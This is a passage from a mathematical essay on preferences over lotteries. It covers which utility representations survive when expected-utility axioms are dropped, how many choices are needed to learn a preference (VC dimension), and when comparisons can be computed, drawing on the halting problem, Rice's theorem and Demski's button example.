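McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) recall in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves found completeness "very dubious". In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed the first version of the theory that does not assume completeness.

Removing completeness affects the other axioms. *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries* (Sauro 2017) shows that six sets of axioms that are equivalent for complete preferences are no longer equivalent when some lotteries are incomparable. The form of continuity used so far also fails for the agent who prefers one lottery to another only when it gives a higher chance of a or of at least b, and no lower chance of either. This agent prefers a to b and b to c, but regards no gamble between a and c as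 exactly as good as b. In the form of continuity that suits incomplete preferences, if pₖ ⪰ qₖ for every pair in a sequence, and the pairs approach (p, q), then p ⪰ q.

With this change, a set of utility functions represents the relation, and p ⪰ q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved this for finite outcome sets and for certain infinite ones in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. The set for the agent just described contains two functions, one with β = 0 and one with β = 1.

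The arrows in the triangle show how large a committee three outcomes require. By independence, if an arrow is an improvement, so is any longer or shorter arrow in the same direction. By transitivity, one improvement followed by another is an improvement. The improving arrows therefore form a convex cone, which in the plane is a wedge, and the limit form of continuity ensures that the wedge contains its edges. Two directions determine a wedge, whatever the preferences, and each edge corresponds to one utility function. (A half-plane is a wedge whose edges point in opposite directions, and it gives ordinary expected utility.)

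If a is best and c is worst, the two numbers are the lowest and highest β on the committee. Expected utility changes linearly with β, so members between these extremes never change the committee's preference. Suppose the extremes are 0.2 and 0.6. The committee prefers (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) because the first lottery has higher expected utility at both extremes (0.35 against 0.34 at β = 0.2, and 0.55 against 0.42 at β = 0.6). If the extremes were 0 and 1, the committee could not compare the two lotteries.

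Adding a fourth outcome d, a prize of $2 million with utility γ, makes each possible committee member a pair (β, γ), which is a point in a square. The committee fills a convex region of that square. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) uses the fact that a closed convex cone of arrows determines a closed convex cone of utility functions, and vice versa. Different closed convex regions of the square therefore give different relations. An interval has only two endpoints, but a region can be a triangle, a thousand-sided polygon or a disc.

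A disc requires infinitely many utility functions, yet it can have a short description. Let its centre be β = 0.6 and γ = 0.8, and its radius 0.1. Then p ⪰ q exactly when

D ≥ 0.1 × √(Δb² + Δd²),

where D is the difference in expected utility at the centre, and Δb and Δd are the differences in the chances of b and d. This agent prefers d for certain to a 65 per cent chance of a (with c otherwise), because D = 0.15. It cannot compare d with a 75 per cent chance of a, because D is only 0.05. Three numbers settle every comparison.

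Most regions have no such formula. For example, we can number infinitely many separate arcs on the rim of the disc and, for each one, either leave the disc as it is or cut off the sliver between the arc and its chord. Every combination of cuts leaves a convex region, and each gives a different relation, even over rational lotteries. Specifying one of these relations takes an infinite list of yes-or-no choices, so finite lists of fractions cannot describe them all. A single real number could encode the whole list in its digits, but the description would still contain an infinite list.

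An agent may build an incomplete relation by stating some preferences and adding everything the axioms imply. If it states k comparisons, the cone is a pyramid whose edges are among the k stated arrows, so those arrows determine the whole relation. Sauro has this use in mind. A user who delegates shopping to a program cannot be expected to rank every possible offer, but the program can use a few stated preferences to discard most offers and ask the user about the rest.

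The result also depends heavily on continuity. If an agent doesn't have to satisfy completeness or continuity, the cone may include only part of its surface. With three outcomes this adds little, because the cone is a wedge with only two edges. With four outcomes, the cone can be round. No direction on a round cone's surface is a combination of other directions in the cone, so the agent can count each surface direction as an improvement or not, independently of the rest. There are as many such relations as there are relations that satisfy no axioms at all. McCarthy and colleagues proved that a function with lexicographically ordered values can represent any relation of this kind, so even a general representation theorem need not make descriptions shorter.

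### Without transitivity

If only transitivity is dropped, a preference relation may have no short description, even with three outcomes. Independence still makes the comparison of two lotteries depend only on the direction from one to the other. Completeness requires that, of any two opposite directions, at least one be an improvement or a tie. Transitivity would force the improving directions to fill a half-plane, but without it they can form any number of separate arcs. Leonetti represents relations that are required only to satisfy independence and to rank every lottery as at least as good as itself. The representation uses a family of committees, and p ⪰ q if every committee has at least one member who ranks p at least as high as q.

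The economist Peter Fishburn found a much shorter form in 1982 by giving up both transitivity and independence and replacing them with weaker conditions. Instead of giving each outcome a utility, it gives each pair of outcomes x and y a number φ(x, y), the strength of the preference for x over y. These numbers are skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). For lotteries, the strength is the average over independent draws from both,

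φ(p, q) = Σ Σ p(x)·q(y)·φ(x, y),

and p ⪰ q exactly when φ(p, q) ≥ 0. The function is bilinear, meaning linear in each lottery separately. As *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes, the values for sure outcomes therefore determine all the others. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different outcomes, which gives three numbers for three outcomes and 45 for ten. One of them only sets the scale. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

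This form can describe an agent who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each with strength 1. Such an agent can still make a sensible choice if lotteries are available. The equal mix of all three outcomes has φ = 0 against every lottery, so no lottery is better than it. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) uses von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that, whatever the cycles, some mix of the available outcomes is at least as good as every other mix.

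The form also fits the Allais paradox. Let φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 11 and φ(a, c) = 13. The preference for b over (0.10, 0.89, 0.01) then has strength −0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 0.01, and the preference for (0.10, 0, 0.90) over (0, 0.11, 0.89) has strength 0.011 × 1 + 0.089 × 13 − 0.099 × 11 = 0.079. Both are positive, which matches the preferences observed in the experiments. Expected utility would require φ(a, c) = φ(a, b) + φ(b, c) = 12, which would reverse the second preference.

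Under expected utility, the indifference lines in the triangle are parallel. Under Fishburn's form, they all pass through one point, or are parallel if that point lies at infinity. For the agent with cyclic preferences, the point is the centre of the triangle, and the preferences cycle around it. For the Allais agent, the point lies outside the triangle, at (−11, 13, −1). The lines fan out without crossing inside the triangle, so this agent's preferences are transitive and violate only independence.

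The short description excludes some inconsistent preferences, such as niplav's reversal. In that example, each lottery yields either a or b, and the agent prefers a 75 per cent chance of a to a 25 per cent chance, but prefers a 30 per cent chance to a 70 per cent chance. When only a and b are possible, φ(p, q) equals φ(a, b) multiplied by the difference between the chance of a under p and its chance under q, so the agent cannot prefer the higher chance in one comparison and the lower chance in another.

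### Without independence

An agent can have niplav's reversal even if its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, meaning that a strict preference remains after any sufficiently small change in the two lotteries. Debreu's theorem shows that a continuous function V represents any such ranking. Any continuous function on the triangle also represents such a ranking, so V can be 1, 4, 2 and 3 at the lotteries that give a with a 25, 30, 70 and 75 per cent chance, and b otherwise. Both of niplav's preferences then hold.

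With two outcomes, a and b, the four axioms leave only three possible relations: a is better, b is better, or everything ties. Without the independence axiom, a relation can depend on infinitely many separate yes-or-no choices. An agent might generally prefer a higher chance of a, but its V might dip between chances of 1/(k+1) and 1/k, for any whole number k from 2 up. Each dip can be present or absent, and if the dips shrink towards zero as k grows, every combination gives a different continuous ranking.

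A skew-symmetric function of pairs of lotteries can represent a continuous and complete relation even if the relation satisfies neither transitivity nor independence, a result that *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) credits to Wayne Shafer's 1974 work. Fishburn's form also uses a skew-symmetric function, but Shafer's need not have the bilinearity that reduces the description to finitely many numbers.

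### Infinitely many outcomes

All these finite lists require finitely many outcomes. Suppose instead the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each lottery can yield only finitely many of them. The four axioms still give a utility function, because calibration works for one outcome at a time. But the axioms don't connect the utility of one outcome to that of another. Even if every utility is 0 or 1, the agent can still choose either value for each outcome separately, so there are as many possible relations as there are sets of whole numbers. Most of them have no finite description in any given language. A short description requires a further assumption, such as that the outcomes are sums of money and utility is the square root of the amount.

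Without continuity, the list of utility functions may be infinite. Nakamura notes that Hausner's proof is nonconstructive and in general does not determine the list's length, and proposes an extra condition on preferences that limits the list to a chosen number of functions. Leonetti proved that, without completeness, a set of utility functions still represents the relation when the outcomes are countable. For every uncountable outcome set, however, some relation satisfies the remaining axioms but has no such representation. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) shows the same division between countable and uncountable dimensions under a weaker form of continuity, and gives an additional axiom that restores the representation.

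### Learning a preference from choices

To predict an agent, an observer has to infer the description of its preferences from its choices. If the class of possible preferences is too flexible, past choices may provide no information about future ones.

The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the length of the longest questionnaire for which every pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. For strict rankings of five options, the four questions "1 or 2?", "2 or 3?", "3 or 4?" and "4 or 5?" have 16 possible patterns of answers, and each fits some ranking. Any fifth question about a new pair closes a loop, so some patterns of answers would be cyclic and fit no ranking. The VC dimension is therefore 4, or N − 1 for N options. Kalai (2003), in *Learnability and rationality of choice*, proved that an observer can learn rational choice among N alternatives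 from a number of examples proportional to N. He also proved that no class of choice rules that treats the alternatives symmetrically is easier to learn in this sense.

To "learn" here means to form a hypothesis from the agent's choices on pairs drawn at random from some source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis must be wrong on at most a fraction ε of further pairs from the same source. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, use the fact that, given a technical condition, this is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. The number of choices required is of the order of (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε.

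Their own results concern uncertainty about the state of the world. An agent chooses between acts that yield known utilities in each state, and the observer has to learn the agent's beliefs. For expected utility, the VC dimension equals the number of states, and without continuity it is at most one higher. In Choquet expected utility, the agent gives a weight to every set of states, and the weights need not add up as probabilities do. The VC dimension then grows exponentially with the number of states. With 10 states, any 11 questions have some possible answers that would refute expected utility. The same guarantee for Choquet expected utility takes more than 250 questions with 10 states and more than 180,000 with 20.

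In a third model, max–min expected utility, the agent has a convex set of probability distributions and judges each act by its worst expected utility over the set. The model's VC dimension is 2 with two states and infinite with three or more, because the set is an interval with two states but can be any convex region of a triangle with three. One can cut slivers from such a region independently, as with the disc above.

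Basu and Echenique say that their methods also apply to lotteries with known probabilities, and the corresponding figures are easy to derive. An expected-utility comparison depends on which side of a plane the arrow from q to p lies, so the VC dimension for n outcomes is n − 1. Dropping continuity does not change this, because no finite questionnaire can distinguish a lexicographic agent from an expected-utility one. Fishburn's form has a VC dimension of at most n(n − 1)/2. Without completeness, the dimension is finite with three outcomes and infinite with four, by the argument about slivers. Without independence, it is infinite even with two outcomes, because a continuous V can fit any answers to questions about separate pairs of lotteries.

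The formula gives about 1,200 choices for expected utility and at most 4,800 for Fishburn's form, up to a constant factor, with ten outcomes, a 1 per cent error rate and 95 per cent confidence. Learning a ranking of the 5,151 lotteries on the grid, assuming only completeness and transitivity, would take more than 500,000 choices. The guarantee covers only pairs from the same source as the examples, so a hypothesis that meets it may still be wrong about unusual lotteries. It also holds only if the agent's preferences belong to the class.

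A class with few parameters can still be hard to learn. Basu and Echenique note that some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension, because one real number can encode unlimited detail. For the classes here that have short descriptions, the number of parameters and the VC dimension are close. The table gives both for lotteries over n ≥ 3 outcomes, with the VC dimension in the last column. Continuity takes the form appropriate to each class.

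| Conditions on the relation | What fixes it | Numbers for 3 outcomes | Numbers for 10 outcomes | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four axioms | The best and worst outcomes, and n − 2 utilities | 1 | 8 | n − 1 |
| All except continuity | At most n − 1 utility functions in order of priority | 1 and a tie-break | At most 36 and a tie-break | n − 1 |
| All except completeness | A convex set of utility functions | 2 | No finite list | Finite for n = 3, infinite from n = 4 |
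| Transitivity and independence only | A convex cone, with or without parts of its surface | 2, and whether each edge belongs | No finite list | Finite for n = 3, infinite from n = 4 |
| Fishburn's conditions | A strength of preference for each pair of outcomes | 3 | 45 | At most n(n − 1)/2 |
| All except transitivity | A set of improving directions | No finite list | No finite list | Infinite |
| All except independence | A continuous function on the simplex | No finite list | No finite list | Infinite |
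| None | A table of all pairs of lotteries | No finite list | No finite list | Infinite |

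## Preferences whose comparisons no algorithm can decide

If an agent's preferences over lotteries on three outcomes satisfy all four axioms, a single number, β, determines every comparison. A program can use β only if it can approximate β. The axioms do not guarantee that any program can, so preferences can satisfy all four and still be impossible to compute.

The usual proof that no algorithm can make certain comparisons is a reduction, which shows how any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, none can make these comparisons.

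### One uncomputable utility

Let u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0, and let u(b) = β be the uncomputable number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, so all four axioms hold.

Suppose a program could compare any two rational lotteries for this agent. We first use it to compare b with an even chance of a and c. The agent prefers b exactly when β is greater than 1/2, which means that the first binary digit of β is 1 and the first program halts. (A tie is impossible because the binary digits of 1/2 are all the same after the first, while infinitely many programs halt and infinitely many do not.) We then compare b with a lottery that gives a with a 75 per cent chance if the first program halts, or a 25 per cent chance if it does not, and otherwise gives c. The result gives the second digit. Each further comparison gives one more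 digit, so ten comparisons reveal which of the first ten programs halt.

Answers to the same questions would let us compute β for any agent, because they show which fractions lie below β and which lie above. *Effectivizing Lusin's Theorem* (2019) uses the general fact that an algorithm can approximate a number to any accuracy from a list of those fractions. MacIver (2021) points out that the classical theorem guarantees only that β exists.

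Only countably many real numbers are computable, so almost every real number is uncomputable, as *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) explains. A β drawn at random from between 0 and 1 would therefore be uncomputable with probability 1, but nothing suggests that agents get their utilities this way. If a program produces an agent's choices between all rational lotteries, then β is computable, because we could find it by running the program on suitable lotteries. An uncomputable β is also an obstacle only at high precision. A program that stores the first 20 binary digits of β can settle every comparison in which the expected utilities differ by more than a millionth.

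### When a comparing program exists

Suppose an agent faces finitely many outcomes, satisfies the four axioms, and is not indifferent between all the outcomes. Suppose also that its utilities are scaled so that the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0. Then an algorithm can compare all rational lotteries if and only if every utility is a computable real number. The scaling is needed because multiplying all the utilities by an uncomputable positive number can make them uncomputable without changing the ranking.

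One half of this follows from the questions above. If an algorithm can compare rational lotteries, it can compare each outcome with gambles between the best and worst outcomes, and so compute that outcome's utility.

For the other half, start with three outcomes and a computable β. Let Δa and Δb be the differences between lotteries p and q in the chances of a and b. Then p ⪰ q exactly when

Δa + β·Δb ≥ 0.

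A program can approximate the left-hand side more and more closely until it is clearly positive or negative. This never happens if the left-hand side is exactly zero, so the program needs another way to detect ties. When β is irrational, only identical lotteries tie, and the program can check for those at the start. When β is rational, the program can store it as a fraction and do the arithmetic exactly. In both cases, some program gives the right answer to every comparison.

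With more outcomes, ties can occur even if the utilities in between are irrational. If b has utility 1/√2 and d has utility 1 − 1/√2, an even chance of b and d ties with an even chance of a and c. Each tie gives a list of n fractions, the differences between the two lotteries in the chance of each outcome. The sum of two such lists, or any fractional multiple of one, also describes a tie, so by linear algebra at most n − 2 lists generate all the others. The program can store these lists and check whether the list for a new comparison is a combination of them. If not, the expected utilities differ, and approximation will eventually show which is larger.

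The proof shows that a program exists without identifying it. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let β = 1/2 if the conjecture is true, and β = 1/2 + 1/2^n if n is the smallest even number that violates it. β is computable, because checking the even numbers up to any k determines β to within 1/2^k. There is therefore a program that compares rational lotteries for this agent, but we do not know whether it should report a tie between b and an even chance of a and c.

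No general method can turn every program that approximates β into a program that compares lotteries. If one existed, it could be applied to the β that equals 1/2 + 1/2^t if some program x halts after t steps, and 1/2 if x never halts. Comparing b with an even chance of a and c would then show whether x halts. This is a form of Gordon Rice's result, cited in the survey *Computability and analysis* (2012), that no algorithm can decide whether two computable real numbers are equal.

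The same gap appears outside decision theory. *Classical consequences of continuous choice principles from intuitionistic analysis* (2012) notes that the usual proof that an algorithm can sort fractions into those below and those above a computable number begins by deciding whether the number is itself a fraction. According to *Randomness and Differentiability* (2011), some program can print the binary digits of any computable number, but no uniform method finds those digits from approximations to the number. The theorem is also limited to lotteries with rational probabilities, since ties become undecidable even for β = 0.6 if the probabilities can be any computable real numbers.

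### Programs that halt

In another example, the outcomes are computer programs and the agent wants one that halts. Programs that halt have utility 1 and the others have utility 0. The agent again maximises expected utility, so its preferences over rational lotteries satisfy all four axioms.

Let s be a program that halts immediately. A program x is at least as good as s exactly when x halts, so an algorithm for comparing sure outcomes would solve the halting problem.

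A table could store the utilities for any finite list of programs, so the difficulty comes from having infinitely many outcomes. An algorithm for comparing lotteries would need one rule that assigns the right utility to every program, and no such rule is computable.

Comparisons can be undecidable even when a computable rule gives the utilities. Suppose the agent is impatient and gives utility 1/(t + 1) to a program that halts after t steps, and 0 to one that never halts. A single procedure can approximate the utility of any program x to within 1/k by running x for k steps. If x halts by then, the procedure gives its exact utility, and if x is still running, 0 is within 1/k of its utility. But x is strictly better than an endless loop exactly when x halts, so no algorithm can decide all the comparisons. The theorem for finitely many outcomes does not extend to this case because no finite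 list of stored ties covers all the programs that never halt. *Computability and analysis* credits Andrzej Mostowski with the corresponding result about infinite sequences of real numbers: a program may approximate every number in a sequence even though no program can compare each of them with every fraction.

### Programs judged by what they do

A software buyer usually cares about what a program does, not how its code reads. Let a program's behaviour be, for each input, the output it gives or the fact that it runs forever and gives none. An agent that cares only about behaviour treats programs with the same behaviour as interchangeable.

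Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, covers all such agents. It states that no algorithm can decide a yes-or-no question about programs if the answer depends only on their behaviour and is not the same for every program.

Suppose an agent prefers a program g, which adds two numbers, to a program l, which runs forever on every input. For any program x, we can write a new program that runs x, ignores the result, and then adds its own two inputs. If x halts, the new program behaves exactly like g, so the agent prefers it to l. If x runs forever, the new program behaves exactly like l, so the agent is indifferent between them. An algorithm that could compare the new program with l would therefore determine whether x halts. The proof of the general theorem uses the same construction.

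The theorem leaves very few computable preferences of this kind. Suppose that every program is at least as good as itself and that an algorithm can compare any two programs. Fix a program y and ask, for each program x, whether x is at least as good as y. The answer depends only on what x does, so by Rice's theorem it must be the same for every x. Since y is at least as good as itself, every program is at least as good as y. This holds for any y, so the agent must be indifferent between all programs.

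This argument doesn't assume completeness, transitivity, continuity or independence. It applies to an agent that maximises expected utility, with utility 1 for programs that add correctly and 0 for the rest, and also to an agent with cyclic preferences. An agent can avoid it by caring about something other than a program's behaviour. An agent that prefers shorter programs has decidable preferences, and so does one that counts how many of 1,000 test problems a program solves within a million steps each. The second agent may prefer one of two programs that always give the same outputs, because the other is slower.

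### A button that may never be pressed

An outcome can also be an entire history of the world. In the essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski discusses an example in which an agent may press a button on any day. A history has utility 10 if the agent ever presses the button, however late, and −10 if it never does. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day.

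Preferences over rational lotteries between such histories satisfy all four axioms because they follow expected utility. But no algorithm that reads the digits one at a time can compare every history with the history of all zeros. If the given history is also all zeros, the algorithm must report a tie after reading some finite number of digits, say a million. It would then wrongly report a tie for a history in which the press comes on day 1,000,001. Even given a program that prints the history, no algorithm can decide every such comparison. For any program x, let the button be pressed on day t if x halts after exactly t steps. A short program prints this history, and comparing it with the history of all zeros would reveal whether x halts, which no algorithm can determine for every x.

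A utility function on infinite histories is computable only in the sense that a program can approximate it. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) requires a lower and an upper bound that a program can compute from the history so far, and both must approach the true utility as the history gets longer. In the button example, the best bounds stay at −10 and 10 until the button is pressed, so they never get closer together if it is never pressed. A computable utility function must therefore be continuous in the sense that events far enough in the future change the utility very little. The button preferences fail this condition but satisfy the continuity axiom, which concerns small changes in probability.

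Demski takes the example as a reason not to require computable utility functions. The essay argues against the view that a rational agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to each complete physical description of the world. Demski prefers a framework from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which agents assign probabilities and values to propositions, and complete descriptions need not exist. Such an agent only has to keep its expectations coherent as it learns more, and never has to evaluate an infinite history.

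Suppose the agent initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and probability 1/2^(n+1) to pressing it on day n. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to about −3.3. After three days, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility about −7.8. These calculations are easy, although the underlying utility function is uncomputable. By the same calculations, the agent should press the button at once, which guarantees a utility of 10.

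Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Demski's essay, was not persuaded that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Kosoy distrusts generality for its own sake and thinks researchers should first understand the simpler case of computable utilities, which they are still far from understanding. Kosoy also doubts that expectations will usually be computable when the utility function is not. Suppose someone picks a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can compute the probability of any finite stretch of history. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, an uncomputable number known as Chaitin's constant. The expected utility is 20 times this number minus 10, so it is also uncomputable.

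Kosoy also objects that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best plan. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which pressing the button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting until day 10 gives 0.9 and waiting until day 100 gives 0.99, so pressing a day later is always better. They prove that a best plan always exists in their setting if the utility function is continuous. Discontinuity does not always cause this failure, since Demski's button example has a best plan.

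Demski replied that the aim was to cover every coherent preference, to avoid excluding some that people actually have, and acknowledged having done nothing yet to confirm that the extra generality helps. The button example shows that an agent can work with computable expectations when its utility function is uncomputable. It is weaker evidence that anyone needs such a function, because a computable one comes very close. Let a press on day t be worth −10 + 20 × 0.999999999^t. Waiting a hundred years then lowers the value of a press by less than a thousandth of a unit, and the bounds on the utility of an unfinished history do approach each other, though very slowly.

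### Preferring uncomputable probabilities

niplav offers a stranger relation as an example of preferences that a computer cannot handle. With two outcomes, a and b, the first lottery is preferred to the second exactly when its chance of a is an uncomputable number and the second lottery's chance of a is a computable one.

The relation is incomplete because it does not rank any two rational lotteries against each other. Transitivity and the continuity axiom hold vacuously. Both apply only when p ⪰ q ⪰ r, which is impossible because the chance of a under q would have to be both computable and uncomputable. Independence fails. Let x be an uncomputable number between 0 and 1, and let p, q and r give a with probabilities x, 1/2 and 1 − x. The agent prefers p to q. But an equal mix of p and r gives a with probability 1/2, while an equal mix of q and r gives it with probability 3/4 − x/2, which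 is uncomputable. Mixing both lotteries with r therefore reverses the agent's preference.

One sentence defines the relation, so these preferences are compressible. They also pose no obstacle in practice. If a program can print a lottery's probabilities or approximate them to any accuracy, those probabilities are computable. The relation never holds between two such lotteries, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for all such pairs. The relation also fails for almost all other pairs, because if we draw both lotteries at random, the second has an uncomputable chance of a with probability 1.

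The preference for programs that halt is a better example of a relation that has a short description and still defeats every algorithm.

### How far from decidable

Some undecidable comparisons are harder than others. A family of questions is limit computable if some program answers each question with a series of guesses that changes only finitely many times and settles on the correct answer. The program need not indicate when it has made its last change. Every semidecidable family is limit computable, because a program can guess "no" and switch to "yes" if it finds confirmation.

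The impatient agent's strict preferences are semidecidable. A program can approximate the two lotteries' expected utilities more and more closely until it finds a gap between them, but if the lotteries tie, it runs forever.

The patient agent cares only whether a program halts, and its preferences are limit computable but not semidecidable. To guess whether x is at least as good as y, we run both programs and treat each as endless until it stops. The guess starts as "yes", changes to "no" if y stops first, and changes back to "yes" if x stops later. For lotteries over m programs in total, the guess changes at most m times. The relation is not semidecidable because an endless loop is at least as good as y exactly when y never halts, and no algorithm can confirm that in every case. Preferences about the button are also limit computable but not semidecidable if programs supply the histories.

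So are the preferences of the agent whose β encodes the halting problem. A program can start with the estimate 0 and add 1/2^n whenever it finds that the nth program has halted. The estimates rise towards β, so β is lower semicomputable, meaning a program can approximate it from below. No program can compute how close each estimate is to β. (Ernst Specker, as *Computability and analysis* recounts, constructed a computable, bounded, increasing sequence with an uncomputable limit.) As the estimate rises, the guess about any two lotteries changes at most once. The relation has no gaps and no ties between different lotteries, so for different lotteries p ⪰ q is false exactly when q ⪰ p is true. If the relation were semidecidable, it would therefore also be decidable, which it is not.

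Preferences are harder to decide when an agent wants a program that halts on every input. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) describes the standard scale for such problems, the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate before a condition that a program can check. "There is a step at which x has stopped" uses one of these phrases. "For every input, there is a step at which x has stopped" uses two. An agent that tolerates finitely many failures needs three, as in "There is a number such that, for every input beyond it, there is a step at which x has stopped." None of these questions has an equivalent form lower on the scale.

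The limit lemma, a standard theorem, states that a question is limit computable exactly when it can be written both in a form that begins "there is … for every" and in a form that begins "for every … there is". The question of whether a program halts on every input can be written only in the second form, so this agent's preferences are not limit computable, although they satisfy all four axioms. An agent with three outcomes can also have a β whose nth digit records whether the nth program halts on every input.

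| What the agent prefers | Axioms that hold | Comparisons between lotteries that programs can name |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with β encoding which programs halt | All four | Limit computable |
| Programs that halt | All four | Limit computable |
| Programs that halt sooner | All four | Strict preference is semidecidable |
| Programs that halt on every input | All four | Beyond limit computable |
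| Histories in which someone presses the button | All four | Limit computable |
| Uncomputable probabilities to computable ones | Transitivity and continuity, because they never apply | Decidable: the answer is always "no" |

The last row changes if the lotteries are given as infinite strings of digits that may be uncomputable. Even a method that can keep revising its guess then fails. Suppose a method guesses whether a number is computable as it reads more and more of the digits. We feed it zeros until it guesses "computable", as it eventually must, because a number that ends in endless zeros is computable. We then feed it the digits of an uncomputable number until it guesses "uncomputable", return to zeros, and keep alternating in this way. The guesses never settle, so the method fails for the number we have built.

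The way a lottery is described can also make simple preferences hard to compute. Kaminski and Katoen study programs that toss coins, and such a program can describe a gamble. For example, a gamble could toss a fair coin, pay $1 on heads, and on tails run a program Q and pay $1 if Q halts. Its expected value is $1 if Q halts and 50 cents if it does not, so an agent that maximises expected money prefers it to a sure 50 cents exactly when Q halts. This comparison is semidecidable, because a program can add up the payoffs it has found so far, weighted by their probabilities, and stop when the total passes 50 cents.

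Upper limits on a gamble's value are harder to check. Let a second gamble choose an input for Q by coin tosses, with every input possible, and pay $1 if Q halts on it. This gamble is as good as a certain $1 exactly when Q halts on every input, so the comparison is not limit computable. Kaminski and Katoen show that the comparison is just as hard for a gamble that ends with probability 1. It chooses an input and a number k by coin tosses, runs Q on that input for k steps, and pays 2^(k+1) dollars if Q stops at exactly the kth step. The size of the prize offsets the small chance of choosing the right k, so the expected value is again 1 only if Q halts on every input.

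## Comparing lotteries when probabilities are real numbers

A program can read the probabilities of a rational lottery in full. But most lotteries in the triangle have irrational probabilities, and nobody knows the exact chance that a bent coin lands heads. A program can read such numbers only to finite precision, which is enough to confirm many preferences but never a tie, even for the agent with β = 0.6.

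### How a program reads a real number

In the standard approach, the program receives a real number as an endless list of fractions, the nth of which is within 1/2^n of the number. For 1/√2, the list could begin 1/2, 3/4, 0.7. If the result is also a real number, the program writes a list of the same kind and can never change a fraction it has written. Lopez-Wild explains in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that if the program could revise its output, a reader would never know anything for certain about the result.

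A program that reads and writes real numbers as decimal digits cannot multiply by 3. Suppose the input begins 0.3333. The product may be slightly less than 1 or slightly more, so its first digit is 0 or 1, and the program cannot determine which as long as the 3s continue. If they continue forever, it never writes anything. With fractions, the program can write 1 as its first approximation and improve on it later.

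The program has to write each output fraction after reading only finitely many input fractions. Suppose it reads ten and then writes a value within 1/100 of the correct result. It would write the same value for any other number that fits those ten fractions, so the results for all these numbers lie within 1/100 of that value. Numbers that are close enough together therefore have results that are close together, which means that every computable function of real numbers is continuous.

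A function that jumps is therefore not computable. An example is the function that equals 1 when x is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If every fraction in the input list is 1/2, the program must eventually write a value close to 1. But the fractions read by then also fit a number slightly below 1/2, for which the correct result is 0.

A continuous function may not be computable. Multiplication by a real number β is always continuous, but if β encodes the halting problem, no program can multiply by it.

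### Why no useful relation is decidable

Suppose a program takes any two lotteries with real probabilities and always stops with the correct answer to whether the first is at least as good as the second. Suppose also that it answers "yes" for one pair and "no" for another. The program reads only finitely many fractions approximating the probabilities before it stops, so it gives the same answers for nearby pairs. We can therefore choose both pairs to have rational probabilities.

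We can change the first pair into the second gradually by moving both lotteries along straight lines in the triangle. We then run the program on the pair halfway along. If it outputs "yes", we keep the second half of the path, and if it outputs "no", we keep the first half. Either way, the remaining path has a "yes" at one end and a "no" at the other. Repeating this step narrows the path down to a single pair m, which has "yes" pairs and "no" pairs arbitrarily close to it. But the program also stops on m after reading finitely many fractions, so it must give the same output for all pairs close enough to m, which is a contradiction.

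The program must therefore give the same answer for every pair, so a decidable relation over real-valued lotteries holds either between every two lotteries or between none. If each lottery is at least as good as itself, the agent must be indifferent between all of them, just as Rice's theorem implied for agents that judge programs by their behaviour. The argument relies only on the set of lotteries being connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces, and uses none of the four axioms.

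The comparison remains uncomputable even if we allow only computable probabilities and give the comparing program the text of the programs that produce them, which could contain information that the fractions do not. Suppose the answer for m is "yes". For any program x, we can write a program that prints approximations to m while x runs. If x halts, the new program switches to a "no" pair close enough to m to fit everything it has printed. It therefore describes m if x runs forever and a "no" pair if x halts, so the comparing program could be used to solve the halting problem.

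### Strict preferences and ties

For the agent with β = 0.6, the lottery p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has expected utility 0.5. Let q yield a with probability t and c otherwise, so that its expected utility is t. If t = 0.47, a program can confirm that p is better once it has approximated t to within 0.01. If t is exactly 0.5, every approximation is consistent with values slightly above and below 0.5, so the program runs forever.

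The same method works for any two lotteries, so strict preference is semidecidable, but indifference is not. An algorithm that confirmed the tie at t = 0.5 would have to stop after reading t to within, say, a billionth. It would therefore also report a tie when t exceeds 0.5 by a tenth of a billionth, even though q is better there. The relation p ⪰ q is not semidecidable either, because confirming it at t = 0.5 would also require knowing t exactly. Definitions of computable preference over real-valued options therefore usually begin with strict preference.

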